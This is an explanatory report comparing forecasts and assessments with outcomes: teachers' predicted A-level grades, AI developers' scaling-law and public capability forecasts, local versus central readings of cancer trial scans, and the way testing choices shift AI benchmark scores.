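In a 2018 survey of 565 teachers and advisers in England, 41% described their school's predictions as "stretching" or "highly aspirational". The share was 28% in sixth-form colleges, which fits their smaller overpredictions, though only 55 respondents worked in one. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents said that the entry requirements of a student's first choice were important in predicting grades. Using entry requirements is harder to defend than predicting what a student could achieve on a good day, because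 applying to a more demanding course does not make a student better at physics. UCAS's current guidance tells schools to set predictions independently of students' choices.

Predictions made for another purpose can be much less optimistic. FFT Education Datalab's *Prediction accuracy at Key Stage 4* (2025) compared about a million GCSE predictions from 740 schools with the results. Schools submitted the predictions to a research project in May and June, around the time of the exams, and no university place depended on them. In almost every subject, the average prediction was within a quarter of a grade of the average result. Yet in all but four subjects, fewer than half of the individual predictions were right. In English literature, the averages were almost identical, but only 34% of predictions matched the grade awarded.

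This suggests that much of the bias in university predictions comes from their purpose or timing, while much of the noise would remain even if teachers stopped being optimistic. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of purpose, because the exams, students and time of year also differ. Forecasts can also be optimistic when no university place depends on them. The 2014 GCSE forecasts that Lee and Walter describe went only to an exam board, yet they were too high three times as often as too low.

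Deliberate optimism also does not explain why teachers differ so much in how optimistic they are. In 2019 the average overprediction ranged from 0.57 of a grade per subject in East Sussex to 1.05 in Staffordshire, and adjusting for differences between students barely narrowed the range across counties. UCAS has never said how often a student should reach a "positive circumstances" grade, so a teacher whose students reach their predictions half the time and one whose students reach them a tenth of the time can both claim to follow the definition.

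Having less information could make teachers less accurate, whether they predict a student's average result or the result on a good day. Students in England used to take AS levels halfway through their A-level course, and the results helped teachers predict. After a reform separated the two qualifications, many students stopped taking AS levels. UCAS thinks this may be why more applicants in England fall four or more grades short of their predictions than in Wales or Northern Ireland, which kept AS levels as part of the course. With less information, a teacher predicting the average result would make larger errors in both directions. A teacher predicting the result on a good day would also overpredict by more, because the less she knows about a student, the further a good result can be from an average one.

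Comparing forecasts with results cannot show whether a teacher reported what she believed. If she expects a B but writes A to help a student get a university offer, the data look the same as if she had expected an A. The comparison also cannot separate her errors from marking errors. FFT Education Datalab points out that a teacher may correctly predict that a student will produce work worth a grade 4, but imperfect marking may give it a 3 or a 5. A prediction can also miss because a student who was on course for an A when the teacher made it stopped working in the spring.

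A prediction can also change the result. Suppose a student is heading for a C, and a prediction of an A encourages her to work hard enough for a B. The recorded error is one grade, although the prediction was two grades above the C she was heading for. A high prediction can have the opposite effect if it wins a student an unconditional offer, which guarantees a place whatever the results and may remove a reason to work. Lee and Walter suggest that such offers contributed to the rise in overprediction before 2015.

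UCAS's reports to schools could help show whether the optimism is deliberate, because teachers who overpredict by mistake can use them to correct themselves, while those who do it to win offers for their students learn nothing that would make them stop. Tes' *Ucas pilot aims to improve accuracy of predicted grades* (2025) described a pilot in which more than 1,000 schools and colleges took part, and UCAS now produces the reports every year.

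## Forecasts checked against results: AI developers on future models

Teachers make hundreds of thousands of predictions that are checked against exam results every summer. AI developers make far fewer forecasts, and many of those are too vague to score. The most precise ones are about *training loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers and researchers also forecast scores on particular tasks, such as writing short programs. Company leaders publicly predict roughly when AI will be able to do something, and these predictions are the hardest to check and the most useful for attracting investors.

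### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its loss is low if it gave a high probability to what actually came next. Training takes computing power, known as compute, and more compute lowers the loss along a fairly smooth curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the curve with a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = aC^b + c

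Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

To forecast a large training run, the developer trains several small models by the same method, finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that fit their losses, and puts the large run's compute into the formula. Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, reach losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. These losses fit a formula in which *c* is 1 and the rest of the loss falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. A run with 10,000 times the compute of the third should reach a loss of about 1.52.

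Such a long extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the third loss had been 2.30 instead of 2.28, the same method would have predicted 1.69. Developers therefore need a training method that behaves the same way at every size, and more than three small runs.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on a collection of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data. It based the forecast on models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and made it shortly after the run began, without using partial results. It reported that the forecast was highly accurate and published a graph, but did not state the size of the error.

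OpenAI had good reason to want an honest forecast, because an overoptimistic one could have wasted a very expensive training run. It said that extensive tuning is not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's, so the company had to rely on what it learned from small models. But OpenAI also chose which forecasts to publish, and it kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

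### Scores on particular tasks

A regulator cares more about what a model can do than about its loss. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, based on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

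OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of this exercise. Small models solve such problems so rarely that nobody can estimate their success rate and extrapolate it to larger models. This is a serious gap for a regulator, because a dangerous new ability may be one that small models lack entirely.

Some scores also change direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing £100 and a 10% chance of winning £20 is a bad one, even if the gambler wins. But the model first sees examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so it can learn to look at the outcome and ignore the odds. Larger models did worse on this task than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended the old trend would have predicted a poor score for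 GPT-4.

Multiple-choice tests cause a different forecasting problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 25% to 45%. The model now chooses the wrong answer even though it has become better at recognising the right one.

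Researchers disagree about how common such problems are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

More flexible methods forecast more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its loss and its accuracy so far. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But it needs early results from the model being forecast, so a regulator could use it only once training has begun.

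Unstable scores limit how accurate a forecast can be. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used smaller models to predict how a model with 13 billion parameters would score on 30 tasks. It suggests that fluctuations in the large model's score near the end of training set a lower limit on the forecast error. Scores on trivia questions with short, exact answers were easier to predict than an average over many tasks. Scores also depend on test conditions, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text supplied with each question to the formula for predicting them.

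### Public predictions

An error of two or three percentage points is tiny compared with the errors in public forecasts of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

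| What people forecast | Whose forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
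| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd's two test forecasts were far too low, even though they were higher than most people's. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

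Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so they did not underestimate everything. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he misjudged how scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

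An earlier tournament shows a similar pattern. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields forecast, among other things, AI scores on three tests and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on average across these four questions, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI won in 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

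But other results from the same tournament suggest that the experts may have been lucky, since people who expect rapid progress will look accurate when their field happens to advance rapidly. Producing hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

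Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than AI experts do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat them at forecasting by 2028, while AI experts expected 2030 and the public 2033. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters by July 2026. The superforecasters, who were predicting progress in their own field, came closer than the AI experts.

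### Dario Amodei on AI-written code

The best-known prediction by a company leader shows how much the judgment of a forecast can depend on its wording. On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of a world in which AI writes 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) left out the "may" and reported that he predicted AI would write all code within a year.

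Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was wrong. After the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Claude estimated that AI wrote only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use, though a chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence.

Later surveys and company figures still fall short of 90%. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). A 2026 survey of developers by the software company JetBrains found a share of 47% (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, AI agents started just over 40% of proposed changes in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents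 opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). These sources count different things, since a proposed change can contain anywhere from one line to thousands.

The prediction looks better if Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" within the company, but when the interviewer asked whether that meant all of Anthropic's code, he replied "on many teams". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AIs wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic had added to its shared programs. The share might be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

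Greenblatt guessed that Amodei's prediction would take 9 to 15 months to come true at Anthropic. In January 2026, after about ten months, the head of Anthropic's coding product said publicly that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). This is also an insider's claim, without a published method, but it suggests that Amodei was too early by months rather than years.

Even an accurate count of AI-written code might exaggerate AI's effect on programmers' work. A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI might well be writing 90% of new code, but noted that much of it was software nobody would otherwise have written. If a programmer still writes 100 lines and has AI write 900 more for small experiments, AI has written 90% of the code without taking over any of the programmer's original work.

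### How much AI speeds up AI research

Greenblatt was more accurate than Amodei on code. He estimated that a full forecast, had he written one down, would have given what happened about twice the probability that Amodei's did. But he seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

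METR did not attribute the whole increase to AI, so that comparison needs some care. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. METR also would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and Greenblatt's forecast would be about right at the bottom of that range.

Other outsiders had also expected less. Lifland and colleagues are known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, but less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the probability of a speed-up this large was below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration either. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the result pointed to much faster progress than most external researchers had projected.

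One reason may be that outsiders see only released models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone can support the view that progress has hardly sped up, but that this view fails once the unreleased ones are included. Anthropic had these data, and about six weeks before METR's report it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Although this was an estimate of the present rather than a forecast, it was closer than the outsiders' expectations.

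Forecasts of larger accelerations cannot be checked yet. In a pilot survey by METR (2025), eight experts gave a median probability of 20% to a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. These groups are too small to tell us much about experts or superforecasters in general.

### Correct the leaders or replace them?

Todd's evidence suggests that a regulator would have been less accurate if it had replaced company leaders' predictions with those of superforecasters or the public. The leaders were biased, but the outsiders were more biased in the other direction. Correcting the leaders' predictions would have worked better, as Todd found that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what leaders expected in six would have done well. Amodei's prediction fits this pattern if it was about Anthropic's code, but not if it was about all code.

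A regulator should not put much trust in that correction, because Todd derived it from the same forecasts it is meant to correct. There are also fewer independent tests than the number of forecasts suggests. Scores, revenue and research speed all depend on how fast AI is improving, so a forecaster who is wrong about the pace will be wrong about all of them. Ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other provide about as much information about the average bias as 1.2 unrelated forecasts. If AI progress slows, the superforecasters could look much more accurate than the leaders.

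The choice of predictions also affects the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of the "loudest" predictions, counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, and its misses include Amodei's. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, and a tracker that marks each one right or wrong treats a four-month delay the same as a 40-year delay. Forecasters who judge their own records err the other way, toward leniency. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that AI had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is small for a ten-year forecast but very large for a six-month one.

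Leaders also have a commercial interest in predicting fast progress, and they face few consequences if an offhand remark in an interview turns out wrong. Greenblatt puts much more trust in precise claims in Anthropic's official reports, which have more safeguards against false statements. He suggests that the company publish forecasts for the next three to twelve months, with clear rules for deciding whether they came true. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to record forecasts of various abilities before training large models, and hoped that others would do the same. If developers gave a regulator such forecasts before every large run, the regulator could estimate each company's bias from that company's own record.

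## The same scans read twice: cancer trials

In many cancer trials, the trial's own doctor and an outside radiologist read the same scans. If the doctor sees a growing tumour and the radiologist does not, later events can't explain the disagreement, as they might explain a wrong forecast. Researchers can therefore compare the two readings to test whether doctors who know which patients received the new drug tend to favour it, although the radiologist may be the one who is wrong.

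### From scans to a hazard ratio

Hospitals scan the patients in a trial at fixed intervals, for example every six or twelve weeks. The doctor measures selected tumours and compares their size with earlier scans. Under the usual rules, a 20% increase in their diameter or clear growth elsewhere counts as progression. Progression-free survival ends at progression or death, whichever comes first.

Trials usually summarise progression-free survival with a *hazard ratio*, which compares how quickly patients in two groups progress or die. Suppose that each week 30 of every 1,000 remaining patients on the standard treatment progress or die, compared with 20 of every 1,000 on the new drug. The hazard ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, and a ratio below 1 favours the new drug. Eljilany, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma*, translate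 such ratios into time. If half the patients on the standard treatment progress or die within 10 months, a hazard ratio of 0.70 means that half of those on the new drug do so within about 14.3 months, and a ratio of 0.76 means about 13.2 months.

Doctors often know who is getting the new drug because the trial is open-label, meaning the treatment isn't hidden. Hiding it can be impractical, for instance when one group receives infusions and the other takes tablets. In a double-blind trial neither patients nor doctors are told, but side effects can still reveal the treatment, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Systematic bias between blinded independent central review and local assessment*. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* covers 237 large trials with progression-free survival as the main measure. Only 44% were double-blind,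 47% used blinded central review, and about a quarter reported neither.

For a central review, the hospitals send copies of the scans to outside radiologists, who aren't told which treatment the patient received and don't see the clinical notes. The radiologists judge for themselves whether each patient's cancer progressed and, if so, record the date. The trial's statisticians then calculate a second hazard ratio from these dates and compare it with the first.

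### Why many mistakes can leave the result unchanged

Doctors can misread a lot of scans without misjudging the drug. The table starts from the weekly figures above and adds different mistakes.

| What the doctors do | New drug | Standard treatment | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every scan correctly | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Miss one progression in ten in both groups | 18 | 27 | 0.67 |
| Miss one in ten on the new drug only | 18 | 30 | 0.60 |
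| Report five false progressions in each group | 25 | 35 | 0.71 |

If doctors miss a tenth of progressions in both groups, the ratio doesn't change, because both numbers shrink in proportion. Over a whole trial this is only approximately true, since most missed cases are found at a later scan. Equal numbers of false alarms in the two groups make the drug look slightly worse than it is. Only the third row makes the drug look better than it is, even though the doctors make two mistakes there, compared with five in the row above.

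Real trials often resemble the harmless rows. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports a central review of an ovarian cancer trial. The reviewers rejected the doctors' finding of progression for 7% of patients in one group and 8% in another, and found new progressions in about 1% of each group. The evidence that the drug worked was slightly weaker after the review but still very strong.

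VELIA, another ovarian cancer trial, had 1,140 patients. Manasterski's *Investigator-Assessed PFS Reliable Alternative to BICR in Ovarian Cancer Clinical Trials* reports that the doctors and central reviewers agreed on 68% to 85% of patients, depending on the treatment group and type of patient. Despite the disagreements, both sets of readings showed that the drug delayed progression. VELIA gave its comparison group a placebo, however, so its doctors had less chance to favour the drug than those in an open-label trial.

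### The average gap in progression-free survival

Several research teams have pooled trials that had both readings. The table below puts their results on one scale by dividing the central reviewers' hazard ratio by the doctors' own. A figure of 1.05 means the central hazard ratio was 5% higher, so the doctors saw a somewhat larger benefit.

Zhang and colleagues pooled phase III trials, the large trials that usually come before approval. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) included only trials in which doctors knew which treatment patients were getting. Jacobs, Molinelli and colleagues (2024) studied breast cancer, and Eljilany and colleagues studied melanoma. Lian and colleagues, the Roche employees who complained about the cost of central review, used every randomised Roche trial from 2006 to 2020 that had both readings.

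| Source | Trials | Central ÷ local hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 76, various cancers | 1.01 | 0.99–1.02 |
| Funada and colleagues | 92, open-label | 1.05 | 1.02–1.10 |
| Lian and colleagues | 38 comparisons, open-label | 1.06 | 1.02–1.11 |
| Lian and colleagues | 17 comparisons, double-blind | 1.01 | 0.96–1.07 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 24, breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.85–1.10 |
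| Eljilany and colleagues | 12, melanoma | 1.08 | 1.01–1.15 |

(Funada and colleagues published their ratio the other way up, as 0.95. Some of the 76 trials in the first row measured only other outcomes.)

Two other analyses also found little or no bias. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* (Dello Russo and Navarra, 2022) describes a comparison of 27 phase III trials, backed by several drug companies, in which the hazard ratios from the two readings differed by about 3%. In the paper's own set of 28 trials, the difference was about 2%. Either difference could be due to chance. Several of these collections include the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

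The doctors' bias, where it exists, is small. If the doctors' readings give a drug a hazard ratio of 0.70, correcting for a 5% bias would raise it to 0.735. The drug's median progression-free survival would fall from 14.3 months to 13.6, still well above the 10 months on standard treatment.

It is less clear that knowing the treatment causes the gap. The Roche figures fit that explanation, but the difference between 1.06 and 1.01 could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found no difference between open-label and blinded trials, and in the melanoma trials the gap was larger in the blinded ones. Funada and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.11 for immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour, although the differences between drug types could also be due to chance. These drugs can make a tumour look bigger before it shrinks. A doctor who knows a patient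 is on one therefore has a legitimate reason to wait for the next scan before declaring progression, unlike a central reviewer who doesn't know the treatment.

The averages also give large trials more weight. In 17 of the 55 Roche comparisons, the central reviewers found an effect more than 15% weaker than the doctors did, and in only three did they find one at least 15% stronger. The 17 were smaller than most, with a median of 351 patients. Small trials produce larger random gaps, but these should go in each direction about equally often, so doctors' optimism may be a bigger problem in small trials than the averages suggest.

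### Different verdicts without an average bias

A regulator decides on one drug at a time, and individual trials are less reassuring. In 17 of the 76 trials that Zhang and colleagues examined (22%), one set of readings showed a statistically significant benefit on some measure and the other did not. The central readings were the significant ones in nine of the 17. Noise would produce a nearly even split like this in trials close to the threshold for significance. In one melanoma trial, for example, the p-value for the difference in response rates was 0.03 according to the central reviewers and 0.05 according to the doctors. A regulator that switched from one set of readings to the other would see about as many positive trials, but some of them would be different trials.

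In the Roche trials, the two readings led to the same conclusion in 40 of 46 formal tests. Five of the other six were significant only on the doctors' readings. That split is more worrying than the one Zhang and colleagues found, but six cases are too few to show a pattern.

Funada and colleagues found that only 62% of open-label trials with both readings of progression-free survival reported both results. They wrote to authors for missing details 121 times and received enough information once. If companies tend to leave out embarrassing disagreements, the published gap is smaller than the true one. The Roche analysis avoids this problem by including every eligible Roche trial, and it still found an open-label gap of only 6%, though it covers a single company.

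A harder problem is that all of these doctors worked in trials with a central review. Many presumably knew that someone would re-read their scans, and may have been more careful as a result. The comparisons therefore show that doctors' readings are fairly reliable when someone checks them, but not what would happen if regulators stopped checking.

### Response rates without a comparison group

Doctors are more generous when judging whether tumours have shrunk than when judging whether they have grown. *Evaluation bias in objective response rate and disease control rate* pooled 28 phase III trials and found that doctors reported more responses than central reviewers did, for both the new treatments and the comparison treatments. Under central review, the odds of a response were 19% lower for the new treatments and 21% lower for the comparison treatments. A 19% cut in the odds would lower a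 response rate of 40% to about 35%. Because the odds fell by similar amounts in both groups, the comparison between the treatments hardly changed.

Phase II trials are smaller and earlier, and many have no comparison group. In those trials, nothing cancels the excess in the doctors' 40% before it reaches the regulator. Dello Russo and Navarra looked at 33 groups of patients from 20 phase II trials, 12 of which were single-group trials. The doctors reported a higher response rate than the central reviewers in 26 of the 33 groups, with 17.5% more responses on average. The FDA sometimes approves drugs based on response rates from early trials, which is where a central reading has the most to correct.

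Cancellation between groups does not explain everything, because Dello Russo and Navarra found no significant bias in progression-free survival even in phase II trials. Doctors may be more accurate about growth than about shrinkage. But central review has its own bias, so the two readings could also agree because both are too optimistic.

### When the scans stop

Once a doctor decides that a tumour has grown, the patient usually changes treatment and the trial's scans stop. In *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials*, Dodd gives the example of a patient whose doctor sees progression at week 12. The central reviewer sees none on the same scan. The reviewer would need scans from weeks 18 and 24 to find out when progression occurred, but nobody took them.

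Statisticians then *censor* the patient, meaning they count her as free of progression up to week 12 and leave her out after that. The standard method assumes that censored patients would have done about as well as those who remain. That assumption is probably wrong here, since she left the analysis because a doctor thought her tumour was growing. This is called *informative censoring*.

Suppose the doctors in a trial of 100 patients find progression in 20 of them at week 12. The central reviewers agree about ten, and the other ten drop out of the central analysis. At week 18 the reviewers find progression in eight of the remaining 80 patients. The standard calculation gives 90% × 90%, so 81% of patients appear free of progression. If eight of the ten missing patients would also have had clear progression by week 18, the correct figure would be 74%.

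*Exaggeration of PFS by blinded, independent, central review (BICR)* found this pattern in simulations and in three ovarian cancer trials. In those trials, median progression-free survival on the new drug was 6 to 11 months longer by central review than by the doctors' assessment. The paper concludes that the true central median probably lies between the two. Hazard ratios were much less distorted, since both groups lose patients in this way. They could still be wrong if doctors declared progression more readily in one group, so central review does not fully remove the doctors' bias.

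One remedy is to read the scans centrally during the trial and keep patients on treatment until the reviewers confirm progression. CancerNetwork's *Sacituzumab Govitecan Misses PFS End Point in Metastatic Breast Cancer* reports that ASCENT-07, an open-label trial of sacituzumab govitecan in 654 breast cancer patients, did this. The central reviewers still disagreed with the doctors, finding a median of 8.3 months without progression in both groups, while the doctors found 8.4 months on the drug and 6.4 on chemotherapy (CURE, 2025).

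The trial failed because its main measure was the central reading. The doctors' readings gave a hazard ratio of 0.78 (p = 0.008), according to Pharmacy Times' *Sacituzumab Govitecan Shows Early Signs of Benefit in HR+/HER2− Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2025). Almost all of the gap in the medians came from the chemotherapy group, where the doctors declared progression earlier than the reviewers did. The doctors may have been too quick to conclude that the older treatment had stopped working. But early survival figures also leaned towards the new drug, so the central reading may not be the better one.

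### Judgements without a scan

In other areas of medicine, assessors who know the treatment can be far more biased. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which one assessor knew each patient's treatment and another did not. Most outcomes involved judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by 36%, measured as an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 4% to 57%.

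Assessors who knew the treatment misread the groups unequally, recording 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treated groups but only 18% fewer in the comparison groups. In a typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, well within the range for the VELIA trial, where both readings supported the same conclusion. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence against bias, and central assessors should check whether the disagreements favour one group.

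Eight years later, a much larger study with some of the same authors found no average effect of blinding assessors. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, compared trials with blinded assessors to trials of similar treatments with unblinded ones. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio between the two groups' results was 1.01, where a figure below 1 would have meant that unblinded trials exaggerated benefits. The 2012 result on the same scale was 0.64.

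In the 2012 study, both assessors judged the same patients, so little except knowledge of the treatment could explain a consistent gap. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which can differ in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would hide some of the exaggeration from lack of blinding. The 2012 study's design has a different limitation, because few trials use both kinds of assessor and those that do may not be typical.

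The results also conflict less than the averages suggest. The 95% interval is 0.86 to 1.18 in MetaBLIND and 0.43 to 0.96 in the 2012 study, so an exaggeration of about 10% would fit both. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three reviews, covering 83 trials with both kinds of assessor, and got 0.86, with an interval of 0.81 to 0.92. The best estimate for subjective outcomes in general is probably a bias of 10% to 15%, with much larger biases in some trials.

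Cancer doctors' assessments seem to be less biased. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites a ratio of 0.73 for subjective outcomes measured as the time until an event, compared with about 0.95 in open-label cancer trials. Written rules for measuring tumours and the prospect of a second reading may each explain some of the difference.

### Re-reading a sample

If the prospect of a check keeps doctors careful, a regulator may need to audit only a random sample of patients. Dodd describes two rules for deciding whether the sample justifies re-reading the rest:

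- Calculate the hazard ratio from the central readings of the sample. Accept the trial's result if the drug's benefit is still statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients.
- Compare how often the doctors and reviewers disagree in each group. Accept the doctors' readings if the rates are similar, and re-read every scan if they are not.

Suppose the reviewers use the second rule and re-read the scans of 50 patients from each group. If the doctors declared progression later than the reviewers in six patients on the new drug and five on the standard treatment, there is little sign of bias. If the numbers are twelve and three, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and a full review is justified. Nine and five would be hard to interpret, because a gap of that size often arises by chance in samples this small. An audit therefore saves little in small trials, where the Roche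 data also suggest bias is greatest.

The second rule can also miss bias. Dodd reports that FDA researchers tried both methods on 26 completed phase III trials and found them workable, but in a carcinoid tumour trial the comparison of disagreement rates consistently failed to detect a bias. *Testing of evaluation bias for progression free survival endpoint* (2016) offers a formal test for deciding when a sample justifies a full review, and the test performed well in simulations.

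The FDA's cancer advisers discussed such audits in July 2012. Citeline's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events* reported that they supported re-reading only a random sample in some trials, but wanted the FDA to be able to demand a full review, depending on tumour type and trial size. According to Dodd, they advised against abolishing central review because the threat of it helps prevent bias. They did not recommend a particular method. The threat is credible only if trials collect and store every scan, even if nobody re-reads most of them.

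The FDA still generally wants a central review, though it will consider a sample audit. Funada and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) stresses central review particularly when most progressions are identified from scans rather than symptoms. According to Dodd, the EMA is also open to audits but wants trials to set out the procedure in advance. *Indirect treatment comparisons including network meta-analysis* describes a kidney cancer trial for which the EMA requested a central review after the trial's doctors had published their own results.

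The FDA also wants evidence that does not depend on anyone's reading of a scan. Its new draft guidance recommends collecting data on overall survival in randomised cancer trials even when survival is not the main measure, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. In the draft, the FDA (2025) warns that survival times are hard to interpret in trials with only one group. Those trials often have to rely on response rates, the measure that doctors overstate most.

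## The same tests run twice: AI developers' benchmark scores

AI developers usually announce a new model with its scores on several *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a benchmark. If the second score is much lower, the developer may have exaggerated, or the two testers may have run the benchmark differently.

### What a score depends on besides the model

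GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, designed to be hard for non-experts even with internet access. Even a test this simple can be run in several ways. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that reruns many benchmarks, compares four common programs for running this one. The programs word the instructions differently and use different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. When Epoch varied both, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. But scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings, so the differences could be due to chance.

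The tester's choices matter more when the model has to carry out a long task. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its changes to the code pass a set of tests it can't see. The model works through a *scaffold*, software that gives it instructions and tools, such as a file editor. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds could change GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15.

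The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. Averaging over ten attempts still gives about 30%, with less noise. If one success in ten attempts counts as solving the problem, the score is 97%. Some developers instead take the model's most common answer over many attempts, which raises the score if the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake.

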